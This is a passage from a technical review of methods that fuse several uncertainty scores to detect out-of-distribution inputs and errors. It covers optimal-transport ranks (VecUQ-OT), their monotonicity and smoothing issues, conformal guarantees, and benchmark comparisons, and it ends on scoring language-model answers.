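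Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution and Quantile Functions, Ranks, and Signs in dimension d*, extended the method to distributions without a finite mean or variance. They also proved that the ranks are distribution-free, so the probability of any arrangement of ranks in a sample doesn't depend on the distribution that produced the data. Ranks computed separately for each component don't have this property in general.

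### A reference for scores where only high values are alarming

A centre-outward ordering is wrong for uncertainty scores because it treats unusually low scores as extreme. In one dimension, it replaces the distribution function $F$ with $2F - 1$ and ranks each score by the absolute value. A score at the 99th percentile maps to 0.98 and one at the 1st percentile to −0.98, so both have a rank of 0.98. A detector using these ranks would flag the inputs with the lowest uncertainty as well as those with the highest.

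Thurin and colleagues met the same problem in classification, where their scores are absolute errors and low values are good. They solve it by changing the reference vectors to ones with no negative coordinates, where the coordinates of the $i$-th vector add up to $i/n$. The transport map then sends vectors of low scores near the origin and vectors of high scores far from it.

Ordering vectors of uncertainty scores from left to right makes sense because each coordinate has a bad direction. Hallin and colleagues argue that vectors in general can't be expected to have such an ordering, because "left" and "right" lose their meaning in more than one dimension. But changing the reference to get this ordering has drawbacks. *On the Finite-Sample Performance of Measure Transportation-Based Multivariate Rank Tests* (2021) points out that transport maps with non-spherical references lack some of the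 features we expect of quantiles. A positive reference also doesn't guarantee that raising a score raises the rank.

### VecUQ-OT step by step

Kotelevskii and colleagues apply transport ranks to uncertainty scores in VecUQ-OT, the method that produced the fused score in the two-Gaussian experiment. It works as follows:

1. Compute $m$ non-negative uncertainty scores for each of $n$ ID calibration inputs.
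2. Apply min–max scaling to each score separately, which Kotelevskii and colleagues call "feature-wise" scaling.
3. Build a reference grid. Start with a regular grid in the unit cube and transform each coordinate to follow a chosen distribution, either beta or exponential. The default is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. This is the uniform distribution, so it leaves the grid as it is. With four scores and five levels for each, the grid has 625 points.
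4. Find a transport plan between the calibration vectors and the grid.
5. Use the plan to place each new input among the grid points, and take its distance from the origin as its rank.

The plan is a table in which $P_{ij}$ is the share of the total mass that moves from calibration vector $s_i$ to grid point $t_j$. Unlike a strict pairing, it can split one vector's mass among many grid points. With costs $C_{ij} = \lVert s_i - t_j \rVert^2$, the method minimizes

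$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

while every calibration vector sends out its full share of mass and every grid point receives its full share. The second term is an entropy penalty that favours spreading the mass, and a larger $\varepsilon$ spreads it more. The solution has the form

$$P_{ij} = a_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\, v_j$$

Sinkhorn iterations find the factors by setting every $a_i$ so that the rows have the right totals, then every $v_j$ so that the columns do, and repeating until both sets of totals are right.

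A new input with score vector $s$ isn't in the table. The method places it at a weighted average of grid points, called the barycentric projection:

$$R(s) = \sum_j w_j(s)\, t_j, \qquad w_j(s) = \frac{v_j\, e^{-\lVert s - t_j\rVert^2/\varepsilon}}{\sum_\ell v_\ell\, e^{-\lVert s - t_\ell\rVert^2/\varepsilon}}$$

The transport rank is $\lVert R(s) \rVert$. The formula uses only the grid and the factors $v_j$, so it can rank new inputs without solving the transport problem again. With a single score, $R(s)$ rises with $s$, so the inputs keep the order that score gave them.

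### Extreme inputs and outer anchors

A weighted average of grid points can't lie outside the grid, so no matter how high an input's scores are, its rank on the default grid can't exceed $\sqrt m$, the distance from the origin to the far corner.

Kotelevskii and colleagues describe a second problem. They argue that, for an input far from every grid point, the exponential terms become nearly equal. The weights would then depend only on $v_j$, and the image would collapse to a fixed point in the middle of the grid, giving a very unusual input a middling rank.

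To fix this, they add artificial calibration vectors, called outer anchors, before computing the plan. Each coordinate of an anchor is either 0 or five times the highest calibration value of that score. The method uses every combination except all zeros, which gives $2^m - 1$ anchors for $m$ scores. With two rescaled scores, the anchors are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). With four scores, there are 15. The plan should send the anchors to grid points near the outer edge, so new inputs with extreme scores should land there too.

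The formula for the weights doesn't support the claim of a collapse, though. If we expand the squared distance, the term $\lVert s \rVert^2$ appears in every weight and cancels, leaving

$$w_j(s) \propto v_j\, e^{-\lVert t_j\rVert^2/\varepsilon}\, e^{2\,s\cdot t_j/\varepsilon}$$

As $s$ grows, the last factor gives increasingly more weight to the grid points farthest in the direction of $s$. With the default $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $s = (10, 0)$, that factor is $e^{40}$ times larger for a grid point whose first coordinate is 1 than for one whose first coordinate is 0. The image therefore moves to the outer edge. Rounding could still cause trouble, because a program that computes the exponentials directly in standard double precision rounds them all to zero once the input is more than about 19 units from every grid point.

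The limit at the edge of the grid is a problem because inputs with scores 10 times and 100 times the calibration maximum end up in almost the same place, so their ranks nearly tie. Anchors can't prevent this because an input's image still can't leave the grid. Removing the anchors also made almost no difference to accuracy in experiments.

### What heavy smoothing does

The default $\varepsilon$ is large for a grid of width 1. The kernel $e^{-d^2/0.5}$ is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each input spreads its weight over much of the grid.

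We can work out roughly what this does. Suppose the rescaled calibration scores bunch tightly around typical values, as they do when a few outliers set the maximum. Every calibration input then spreads its weight almost evenly over the grid, and each coordinate of a new input's image depends only on how far the matching score is above its typical value:

| Rescaled score minus typical value | Coordinate of the image | Its square |
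|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The squared rank is the sum of one square from the last column for each score. With two scores, raising one by 1 gives a squared rank of 0.59 + 0.25 = 0.84, and raising both by 0.5 gives 0.86. Within the calibration range, the transport rank therefore orders inputs much like a plain sum of min–max scaled scores. Beyond that range, each score's contribution levels off at 1.

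This limit stops one badly wrong score from determining the order, but it also reduces the effect of a single score that is correctly high. With four scores, an input that is extreme on one and typical on the others has a squared rank of at most 1.75. An input that is 0.6 above typical on all four has a squared rank of 1.87, so it ranks as more uncertain.

The method resembles a sum of min–max scaled scores, so it can also be sensitive to outliers. An exact transport map would be less affected, since in one dimension it depends only on ranks.

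### The reference decides the trade-off

With less smoothing, the map comes closer to exact transport, and the choice of reference matters more. The exact map is easy to compute when the scores are independent and the reference coordinates are too. Matching each score to its reference coordinate by rank then gives the gradient of a convex function, so it is the exact transport map. For a uniform reference, each score maps to its percentile as a fraction. For an exponential reference, it maps to $-\ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the p-value on that score. Fisher's rule adds these values, whereas VecUQ-OT takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the largest one more influence.

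The table uses the two inputs from the comparison of votes and joint distribution functions. Each entry is the share of ID inputs that rank as less uncertain:

| Reference | Percentiles (99.9, 10) | Percentiles (90, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 79% | 98% |
| Exponential | 99.8% | 91% |

A detector that flags 5% of ID inputs would flag only the second input with the uniform reference and only the first with the exponential one. The uniform reference requires some agreement between the scores, while one high score is enough with the exponential reference. Anyone using transport therefore still has to choose between these two kinds of rule, but makes the choice through the shape of the reference distribution, where it is easier to overlook.

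The bias of the uniform reference grows with the number of scores. An input with the highest value on one score and the lowest on the others has rank 1. With two independent scores, 79% of ID inputs rank below 1, but with four, only 31% do.

### Limits that the authors state

Kotelevskii and colleagues list three limitations besides those on extreme inputs. First, the method needs a separate calibration set. Second, this set would ideally include OOD inputs, which would show where their score vectors lie and make anchors unnecessary, but collecting them would make the method specific to one kind of OOD data. Third, squared distance may poorly measure the cost of moving one score vector to another, and alternatives could make the computation harder.

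The third limit is that the rank discards direction. Inputs that the transport map sends to (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) get the same rank because both points are equally far from the origin. If the scores are predictive entropy and a Mahalanobis score, the first input is probably ambiguous and the second unfamiliar. A hospital might ask a second doctor to read the first scan and have a technician check the scanner for the second. A user may also want to rank one kind of failure above the other, as in the cost-based rule, but an order based only on distance from the origin doesn't allow this.

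The default reference grid fills a cube, which treats all scores alike but is not isotropic, meaning the same in every direction. Kotelevskii and colleagues describe the reference as isotropic, which would make the direction uninformative. With two scores, however, the grid fills a square, where every point with a rank above 1.2 has both coordinates above 0.66, so only score vectors mapped near the diagonal get high ranks.

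### When the dominated input ranks higher

Transport can also break the monotonicity requirement. Consider calibration vectors $a = (0.2, 0.8)$ and $b = (0.9, 0.85)$ with only two reference points, (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). Since $b$ is higher on both scores, it should rank as more uncertain. The two possible pairings cost:

| Partner of $a$ | Partner of $b$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.0800 + 0.1525 = 0.2325 |
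| (0.6, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.2000 + 0.8325 = 1.0325 |

The first pairing is cheaper. It gives $a$ a rank of 1 and $b$ a rank of 0.85, although $b$ dominates $a$.

The pairing still satisfies the inequality for gradients of convex functions. From $a$ to $b$, the scores change by (0.7, 0.05) and the images by (0.6, −0.4), and the inner product of these changes is 0.42 − 0.02 = 0.40. Under the inequality, a large move along one coordinate can offset a small backward move along another. Here the backward move lowers the rank because the image of $a$ lies far out along the second axis.

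Smoothing doesn't correct the ordering in this example. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $a$ puts 69% of its weight on (0, 1) and $b$ puts 69% on (0.6, 0.6). Their ranks are 0.90 and 0.83. As $\varepsilon$ grows, both images approach the midpoint (0.3, 0.8) and the ranks get closer, but $a$ still ranks higher at every finite $\varepsilon$.

Two reference points are an unusually bad case, however. To see when a reversal can happen on a full grid, we can differentiate the squared rank with respect to the first score:

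$$\frac{\partial \lVert R(s)\rVert^2}{\partial s_1} = \frac{4}{\varepsilon} \sum_k R_k(s)\,\operatorname{Cov}_w(t_1, t_k)$$

Here $\operatorname{Cov}_w(t_1, t_k)$ is the covariance between the first and $k$-th coordinates of the grid points, weighted by $w_j(s)$. For $k = 1$ it is a variance, so that term is never negative. Raising the first score can lower the rank only if a covariance with another coordinate is negative enough to outweigh the variance term. In the example, the two reference points lie on a downward-sloping line, so the covariance is strongly negative. A full grid also has points where both coordinates are low and points where both are high, which make the covariance less negative.

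Correlated scores can still make the covariance negative. Averaged over all calibration inputs, the weights are uniform across the grid, where the coordinates are uncorrelated. If the images of the calibration inputs are positively correlated, the covariances under each input's weights must be negative on average for the total to be zero. Scores from the same network are often positively correlated, so the condition for a reversal is not unusual.

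The size of the effect depends on the amount of smoothing. For two identical scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a normal approximation puts the average covariance at about −9% of the variance. Raising the first score would then lower the rank only where the second coordinate of the image is more than about 11 times the first, which is unlikely with this much smoothing. With very little smoothing, the covariance approaches the negative of the variance, and raising the lower of two nearly equal scores lowers the rank.

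Reversals are therefore probably rare at the default setting, but the algorithm doesn't rule them out. Users can check for them by raising one score at a time for each calibration vector and looking for ranks that fall. A reversal isn't always harmful, since the best weight on a score can be negative. But here a reversal depends on the shape of the calibration data and the reference, not on evidence about which inputs fail.

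### An earlier construction that enforces monotonicity

Novello and colleagues ranked vectors of OOD scores by optimal transport in July 2024, as the fourth of their methods for combining OOD detectors. In September 2025, Kotelevskii and colleagues published VecUQ-OT, which they describe as, to the best of their knowledge, the first attempt at a general ordering of uncertainty vectors. Compared with Novello and colleagues' method, VecUQ-OT adds an explicit formula for the rank of any new input and a wider range of uses, including misclassification detection and text generation.

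Novello and colleagues place reference points on the parts of $k$ nested spheres where all coordinates are non-negative. The spheres have radii $1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. They compute an optimal transport plan between these points and the calibration vectors. Each calibration vector's quantile is proportional to the average radius of the reference points whose mass is transported to it.

The steps so far do not prevent the reversal in the example. The method differs in how it treats new inputs. For a chosen level $Q$, it takes all calibration vectors with quantiles up to $Q$ and draws their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. It then adds further points to enlarge the region until it satisfies the monotonicity requirement. The detector accepts inputs inside the enlarged region and flags those outside. If it accepts a score vector, it therefore also accepts every vector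 that this one dominates.

Suppose the calibration vectors include $a$ and $b$, with quantiles of 1 and 0.85. At level 0.9, the original hull includes $b$ but may leave out $a$. The enlarged region must include $a$ because $b$ dominates $a$. Every enlarged region that includes $b$ also includes $a$, so the final order can't rank $a$ as more uncertain than $b$.

With this correction, the ranking can't follow a banana-shaped cloud as the original ranks do, because a convex hull fills in any bend in the data. Inputs outside the largest region all tie as the most uncertain, however far outside they are. The hull is slow to compute with many scores, so Novello and colleagues also consider a variant based on nearest neighbours.

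### What conformal methods guarantee

Several recent papers use transport ranks for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability. When the answer is a vector, such as a position in the plane, the prediction error is also a vector, and a transport rank turns it into one number so that the method can identify which errors are too large.

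Thurin and colleagues split the calibration set in two. They compute the rank map from the first part and the ranks of the second part with that map fixed. If the second part has $n_2$ examples and the target is $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n_2+1)\alpha \rceil$-th lowest rank. The probability of including the true answer is then between

$$\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha + \frac{n_{\text{ties}}}{n_2+1}$$

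where $n_{\text{ties}}$ is the largest number of examples, counting the new one, that can share a rank. Ties are common because their map sends every vector to one of the reference points. With 200 examples in the first part and 999 in the second, 1,000 ranks have to share 200 values, so at least five must coincide. The upper limit is then at least half a percentage point above the target, unless the method breaks ties at random.

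*Multivariate Conformal Prediction Using Optimal Transport* (Klein, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) uses an entropic map like the one in VecUQ-OT and applies ordinary conformal prediction to the resulting ranks. An earlier version of the paper proves that the lower limit on coverage holds for any approximation to the transport map, even a badly estimated or heavily smoothed one. This is because the guarantee comes from comparing the new rank with other ranks computed in the same way.

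They also warn against fitting a map to one set of data and using 0.95 as the threshold without checking it on fresh data. With the exact map and a reference distribution on the unit ball, 95% of ranks fall below 0.95. But an estimated map doesn't reproduce the reference distribution exactly on new data, so the true rate could be lower than 95%.

*Beyond Uncertainty Sets* (2025) avoids the need for fresh data by ranking each candidate answer's score vector together with those of the calibration examples in one transport problem, which makes the ranks exactly calibrated. In principle this requires solving a separate transport problem for each of infinitely many candidates, but the paper reduces the work to computing one assignment cost per reference point.

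In *Neural Optimal Transport Meets Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, Kondratyev, Fishkov and colleagues (2026) let the rank map depend on the input. They train a neural network whose output is convex in the vector to be ranked and use its gradient as the map. The map is then guaranteed to satisfy the inequality for convex functions, but not to respect dominance, since the pairing of $a$ and $b$ satisfies the same inequality.

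Kondratyev and colleagues also prove that ranking by distance from the origin gives the smallest possible prediction sets under certain symmetry conditions. Under those conditions, a higher rank always means a lower density, and ordering by density is also best for detecting OOD inputs spread evenly over the space. Their main example is a data distribution and a reference from the same elliptical family, such as two normal distributions. In that example, a Mahalanobis distance gives the same order without transport. When the estimated ranks aren't symmetric around the origin, they propose ranking them again.

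For an OOD detector, the corresponding guarantee limits the share of ID inputs that it flags. Reehorst and Schniter's method gives the same guarantee for any fused score, even a random number, so the reason to choose transport over a sum would have to be that it produces a better order. In conformal prediction, Klein and colleagues found that transport gave smaller or better adapted sets mainly when the answer had at most four dimensions. They attribute the difficulty in higher dimensions to estimating the map, and a detector that combines ten or twenty scores would face the same problem.

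## What joint orderings gain on image benchmarks

Kotelevskii and colleagues tested how well VecUQ-OT orders real inputs on three photo datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small ImageNet pictures in 200 classes).

### Three risks and a distance

For each dataset, they trained 20 ResNet-18 networks and grouped them into small ensembles. They fitted the transport map on part of the held-out ID data and tested it on the rest. The score vector had four components. Three come from the ensemble's predictions and use logarithmic loss:

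- Total risk estimates the expected loss on the input.
- Bayes risk is the aleatoric part of that loss.
- Excess risk is the epistemic part.

The fourth is the Mahalanobis score.

Total risk is the sum of the other two risks, so it's already a fused score with equal weights. To be worth using, the transport rank has to order inputs better than this simple sum. These are the averages, with AUROC in the first two columns and the area under the accuracy–coverage curve in the last:

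| Score | OOD detection | Misclassification detection | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused score | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.933 |
| Total risk | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.935 |
| Bayes risk | 0.848 | 0.877 | 0.934 |
| Excess risk | 0.837 | 0.857 | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.661 | 0.639 | 0.822 |

The fused score beat total risk by 0.002 on OOD detection and lost by 0.002 on the other two tasks. Results typically varied by about as much between ensembles, so this is effectively a tie. In individual tests, the fused score led its best component by at most 0.006 and trailed it by at most 0.009.

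The fused score was more robust to a bad component. For networks trained on TinyImageNet, the Mahalanobis score did worse than chance at detecting misclassified images (0.417) and two of the three OOD datasets (0.441 and 0.405). The fused score stayed within 0.004 of total risk in all three cases. One likely reason is that the three risks are closely related and together outweigh a single misleading score. The experiments don't include a vector with mostly misleading components.

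### A perfect score on one pair of datasets

The test of detecting TinyImageNet images with networks trained on CIFAR-100 has a large effect on the OOD averages. Total risk, excess risk and the fused score all reached an AUROC of 1.000 on it, while Bayes risk reached only 0.810 and the Mahalanobis score 0.623.

A perfect score is suspicious here because both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things. A different estimate of total risk scored 0.926 on the same pair. With the same networks, excess risk detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.756, even though they look much less like the training images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, excess risk detected TinyImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.896. A difference in how the files were resized or normalized could produce perfect separation, but Kotelevskii and colleagues don't discuss the result, so its cause is unclear.

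Without this pair, the OOD averages are about 0.858 for the fused score, 0.857 for total risk and 0.852 for Bayes risk. The fused score's lead over Bayes risk falls from 0.026 to 0.006.

Total risk is a better single score for withholding errors with zero–one loss, which counts every error as 1, than with logarithmic loss. In an appendix, total risk with zero–one loss averaged 0.895 on misclassification detection and 0.939 on selective prediction, both higher than the fused score. This agrees with the theorem that, on ID data, inputs should be ranked by their expected loss. On OOD detection, total risk with zero–one loss averaged 0.846 without the suspicious pair, 0.012 below the fused score. These comparisons with the fused score are approximate because the ensembles in the appendix had five members instead of four.

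### Counting Pareto fronts

Kotelevskii and colleagues also compare the scores on pairs of results. Their 15 results, nine for OOD detection and three each for misclassification detection and selective prediction, form 105 pairs. A score is on the Pareto front for a pair if no other score dominates it on those two results. The fused score was on the front in 82.9% of pairs, total risk in 65.7% and Bayes risk in 21.9%. The other two scores were never on it.

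The count favors the fused score but ignores the size of each lead. A score that comes first on one result, even by 0.001, is on the front in all 14 pairs that include that result. Total risk came first outright on six results. Of the 105 pairs, 69 include at least one of those six, which is exactly 65.7%. The fused score came first or tied for first, after rounding, on eight results, which accounts for 84 of its 87 pairs. On seven of those eight results, its lead was 0.001 or less.

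The 15 results also overlap, because misclassification detection and selective prediction use the same networks and images, and both measure how well a score ranks errors as more uncertain than correct predictions. For most pairs of goals, no single component matched the fused score on both, but the difference may be too small for a user to notice.

### Which design choices matter

Kotelevskii and colleagues varied the reference distribution, the scaling and the anchors, which are the artificial extreme vectors added to the calibration data. These are some of the OOD AUROCs for the same four components:

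| Design | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.918 | 0.835 |
| No anchors | 0.918 | 0.835 |
| Exponential reference instead of uniform | 0.917 | 0.831 |
| One scale for all scores | 0.914 | 0.420 |
| No scaling | 0.908 | Failed |

Removing the anchors changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001 on both pairs, but scaling mattered far more. Mahalanobis scores can be much larger than the three risks, so using a single scale for all four compresses the risks into a tiny range. The order then follows the Mahalanobis score, which had an AUROC of 0.405 on ImageNet-R by itself. Without scaling, the differences in size were so large that the transport computation returned undefined values.

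The choice of reference distribution had little effect, probably because of the heavy smoothing. With exact transport, a uniform reference would flag quite different inputs from an exponential one. The ablations don't vary the amount of smoothing, so we can't tell from them whether a map closer to exact transport would do better or worse.

Excess risk alone has an AUROC of 0.9047 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. In three sanity checks, the fused score had the same AUROC when the vector contained only excess risk, five copies of it, or one copy and five constants. A plain sum of scaled scores would also pass all three checks. A harder check would include a different score alongside the repeated one, because duplicates then change the order under Fisher's rule.

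Other experiments combined four versions of one measure, each based on a different loss. Averaged over all 15 results, the combined score roughly matched the best version of total risk (0.8821 against 0.8819) and of Bayes risk (0.870 against 0.871). For excess risk, it averaged 0.844, while the individual versions ranged from 0.796 to 0.853. Combining the excess risk versions protected against choosing the worst one, but using the best one alone would have been better if it were known in advance.

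The paper never compares the transport rank with a plain average of the scaled scores. This is the most important missing comparison because, with the default smoothing, the rank behaves much like that average for ordinary inputs. If the average did equally well, the benefit would come from combining the scores, not from optimal transport.

### Four rules and 28 scores

Novello and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2024, using 28 existing scores. They tested majority votes, empirical joint distribution functions, copulas and their own transport method on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection. They used a ResNet-18 for each CIFAR dataset and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

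There are far too many subsets of 28 scores to test them all, so they tried three ways of searching:

- Best pair tests all 378 pairs.
- Sensitivity analysis tests 1,000 random sets of up to four scores. It then fits a logistic regression to find which scores appear most often in the best sets, and combines those.
- Beam search starts with the best scores, adds one more at a time, and keeps only the few most promising sets at each step.

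All three judge a set by its AUROC on validation data that include OOD images. These are the test AUROCs for the sets found by sensitivity analysis:

| Rule | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.907 | 0.933 | 0.804 | 0.866 | 0.838 | 0.930 |
| Majority vote | 0.911 | 0.956 | 0.819 | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.942 |
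| Empirical joint distribution | 0.902 | 0.961 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.951 |
| Copula | 0.907 | 0.967 | 0.818 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.951 |
| Transport | 0.909 | 0.965 | 0.813 | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.945 |

The gains reached 0.045 on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200. They were close to zero on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, where some combinations did slightly worse than the best single score.

The choice of combining rule made little difference. The four rules averaged between 0.898 and 0.902 over the six columns, compared with 0.880 for the best single scores. Transport was no better than the copula, and a majority vote came within 0.004 of both. The choice of scores to combine could matter more, as it did with p-values. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, the copula reached 0.882 with the set from sensitivity analysis but only 0.851 with the set from beam search.

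Novello and colleagues also found that combining more than four scores brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the AUROC. We would expect this because joint distribution functions become harder to estimate as scores are added.

### Choosing scores with and without OOD data

The best set of scores depended heavily on the OOD images. For the copula, beam search selected a different set in each of the six tests. On ImageNet-200, the set selected for near-OOD images contained the nearest-neighbour distance, predictive entropy and two scores based on pruned features, and it shared no scores with the set selected for far-OOD images.

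Novello and colleagues chose these sets of scores using half of each group of OOD images and tested them on the other half. The test images were new, but they came from the same datasets as those used for choosing. The reported gains therefore show what combining scores can achieve when the user already has examples of the inputs to detect, which users of a deployed detector usually lack.

They repeated the searches with proxy data for users without such examples. The proxy data are images that OpenOOD supplies for tuning detectors, drawn from datasets that don't overlap with the test datasets. This assumes that scores which detect the proxy images will also detect the real OOD inputs. A scatter plot of score pairs on CIFAR-10 supports the assumption, since pairs that did well on the proxy data tended to do well on the test data.

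With proxy data, each search returns a shortlist of score sets instead of a single set. Best pair returns 18, sensitivity analysis 11 and beam search 9. Many of these sets are outside the Pareto front of the single scores for near-OOD and far-OOD detection, so no single score does as well on both. A user still has to pick one set and can't tell from proxy data alone which will work best in deployment.

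### Synthetic OOD data

Ray (2026), in *Beyond a Single Signal*, goes further and creates the OOD examples from the training data. His detector, SPECTRE-G2, computes eight scores, including energy, predictive entropy, ensemble disagreement and Mahalanobis distances. To choose among them, it mixes pairs of training examples:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, x_a + (1-\alpha)\, x_b, \qquad 1.2 \le \alpha \le 3$$

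Because $\alpha$ is above 1, the new point lies on the line from $x_b$ through $x_a$, beyond $x_a$. If $\alpha = 2$, then $x_a$ is halfway between $x_b$ and the new point. The method also adds random noise with four times the variance of the training data.

SPECTRE-G2 rescales each score by its 1st and 99th percentiles on ID data, reverses scores that are usually lower on the synthetic examples, and measures how well each separates those examples from ID data. If the best score has an AUROC of at least 0.72, the detector uses that score alone. Otherwise it averages the best two. It therefore mainly selects scores, and often may not combine any. The algorithm creates the synthetic examples once per training dataset, so it uses the same scores for every kind of anomaly in that dataset, although Ray describes the selection as adapting to each test set.

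He tested it on 12 kinds of anomaly, three of which were altered CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers worked on features from a network trained on ImageNet:

| Change to the images | SPECTRE-G2 | Best of 12 baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted brightness | 0.734 | 0.733 (ODIN, a confidence score) |
| Blur | 0.824 | 0.800 (a classifier trained to recognise noise) |
| Red tint on half the classes | 0.540 | 0.518 (Monte Carlo dropout) |

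No baseline did well on both inverted and blurred images. ODIN scored 0.671 on blurred images, and the noise classifier scored 0.616 on inverted ones. SPECTRE-G2 matched or beat the best baseline on both, without using real OOD data.

SPECTRE-G2 had the highest AUROC on 11 of the 12 anomalies, but on six of those 11 its AUROC was 0.54 or lower, little better than chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing or combining scores, because SPECTRE-G2 uses networks with 256 units per layer and a special training objective, while the baselines use 128 units and ordinary training.

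An ablation on simulated data gives a more direct estimate. The full method averaged an AUROC of 0.5975, compared with 0.5931 for always using only the best score. Combining several scores therefore added only 0.0044 here, although Ray calls it essential. He chose the 0.72 cut-off using validation data from the same dataset, which may favour the full method.

The synthetic examples are based on the assumption that OOD inputs resemble exaggerated training examples or noise. A subtle shift may resemble neither, in which case the scores that detect extrapolated features well may be the wrong choice.

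### A small labelled sample from deployment

The remaining option is to collect labelled examples where the detector will run. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, make the case for this with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They applied nine detectors to its features, first on ordinary photographs and then on microscope images of colorectal tissue. In the tissue test, five kinds of tissue were ID and three others were OOD. These are some of the AUROCs:

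| Detector | Plant and animal photographs | Tissue |
|---|---|---|
| One minus MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 |
| Similarity to class names | 0.977 | 0.312 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.796 |

The best detectors on photographs did worse than chance on tissue images, usually ranking out-of-distribution tissue as more trustworthy than in-distribution tissue. Photographs would therefore have been poor proxy data for choosing which scores to use on tissue.

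Their solution weights each detector by its AUROC $A$ on a labelled sample from the new setting:

$$w = \max(0,\; 2A - 1)$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 0.5 gets zero. The fused score is the weighted average of the detectors' percentiles on ID data. Reversing one minus MSP would have given an AUROC of 0.701 on tissue. Setting its weight to zero therefore discards some information but avoids the risks of a negative weight.

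SABRE adds three language-model agents that decide which detectors to run on each image, up to a limit of three. Wisell and Sekeh compared it with simpler methods on the same tissue data:

| Method | AUROC | Detectors run per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all nine | 0.686 | 9 |
| Weighted average of all nine | 0.787 | 9 |
| Random choice of detectors, same weights | 0.766 | 2.3 |
| SABRE | 0.763 | 2.6 |
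| Best single detector | 0.799 | 1 |

The plain average did much worse than the best single detector because four of the nine detectors ranked inputs in the wrong direction. In the VecUQ-OT experiments, at most one of the four components did. A plain average is therefore not a safe default when many scores may fail together.

The weights recovered most of the loss. The language models did not measurably improve accuracy, since choosing detectors at random with the same weights worked just as well. Wisell and Sekeh draw the same conclusion and credit the improvement to the labelled sample.

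In most of their tests on tissue, SABRE came close to the best single detector without beating it. One exception was a larger CLIP network tested on tissue from different scanners and hospitals, where SABRE scored 0.819 and the best detector 0.804. They argue that a deployed system can't know in advance which detector is best. But the labelled sample used to set the weights also gives an estimate of each detector's AUROC, so a simpler method, which their comparison doesn't include, would be to use the detector with the highest estimate.

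The default labelled sample has 150 images, half of them OOD. Smaller samples may be enough, as SABRE scored 0.781 with 50 labelled images. However, it scored only 0.720 with 200, so the results depend considerably on which images are sampled. The labelled OOD images came from the same three kinds of tissue as the test images, so the weights would be less reliable for a new kind of tissue or an image from a faulty scanner.

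## Combining scores to decide which language-model answers to withhold

When the model picks from a fixed list of labels, combining scores works much the same way for text as for images. Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) for such text tasks in 2023. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes HUQ as dividing texts into three groups. Clear in-distribution (ID) texts get the rank of their aleatoric score among ID texts, ambiguous ID texts get the rank of that score among all texts, and the remaining texts get a total uncertainty score.

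The groups have hard edges, so a small change in one score can move a text to another group and change its position abruptly. Ambiguous ID texts can also rank above OOD texts near the decision boundary. The 2025 paper therefore proposes a smoother formula:

$$(1-\alpha)\,R_E^2\; l_1(U_A) + \alpha\,R_A^2\; l_2(U_E)$$

Here $U_E$ and $U_A$ are the epistemic and aleatoric scores, $R_E$ and $R_A$ are their ranks, and the functions $l_1$ and $l_2$ let each score adjust the weight on the other. The user still has to choose $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the two scores.

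When a language model writes its own answers instead of picking from a list, the definition of a failure changes, and so does what the scores measure.

### What changes with free text

Many written answers are only partly right, such as a translation that conveys most of the meaning but gets one phrase wrong, so researchers grade answers on a scale. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) grades translations with COMET, a model that rates accuracy and fluency, and summaries with AlignScore, which measures how well the content matches the source document.

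One answer can also have many wordings. Suppose a model is asked for the year of a treaty and gives "1648" a probability of 0.40, "in 1648" 0.35 and "It was signed in 1648" 0.25. The year 1648 then has a total probability of 1, but no single wording has a probability above 0.40.

Most uncertainty scores for free text use one of three kinds of evidence:

- Token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Their product is the sequence probability, which tends to fall as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a sequence probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities.
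- Agreement between samples. The model answers the same question several times, and the score is high when the answers differ in meaning. This handles the three wordings of "1648" well, but it misses mistakes that the model repeats every time.
- The model's own assessment. The model states how confident it is, or judges whether its answer is correct.

### The prediction rejection ratio

AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong. For graded answers, a common replacement is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of Malinin and Gales (2021). The system rejects answers in order of decreasing uncertainty, and a curve plots the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected. If $A$ is the area under this curve, then

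$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

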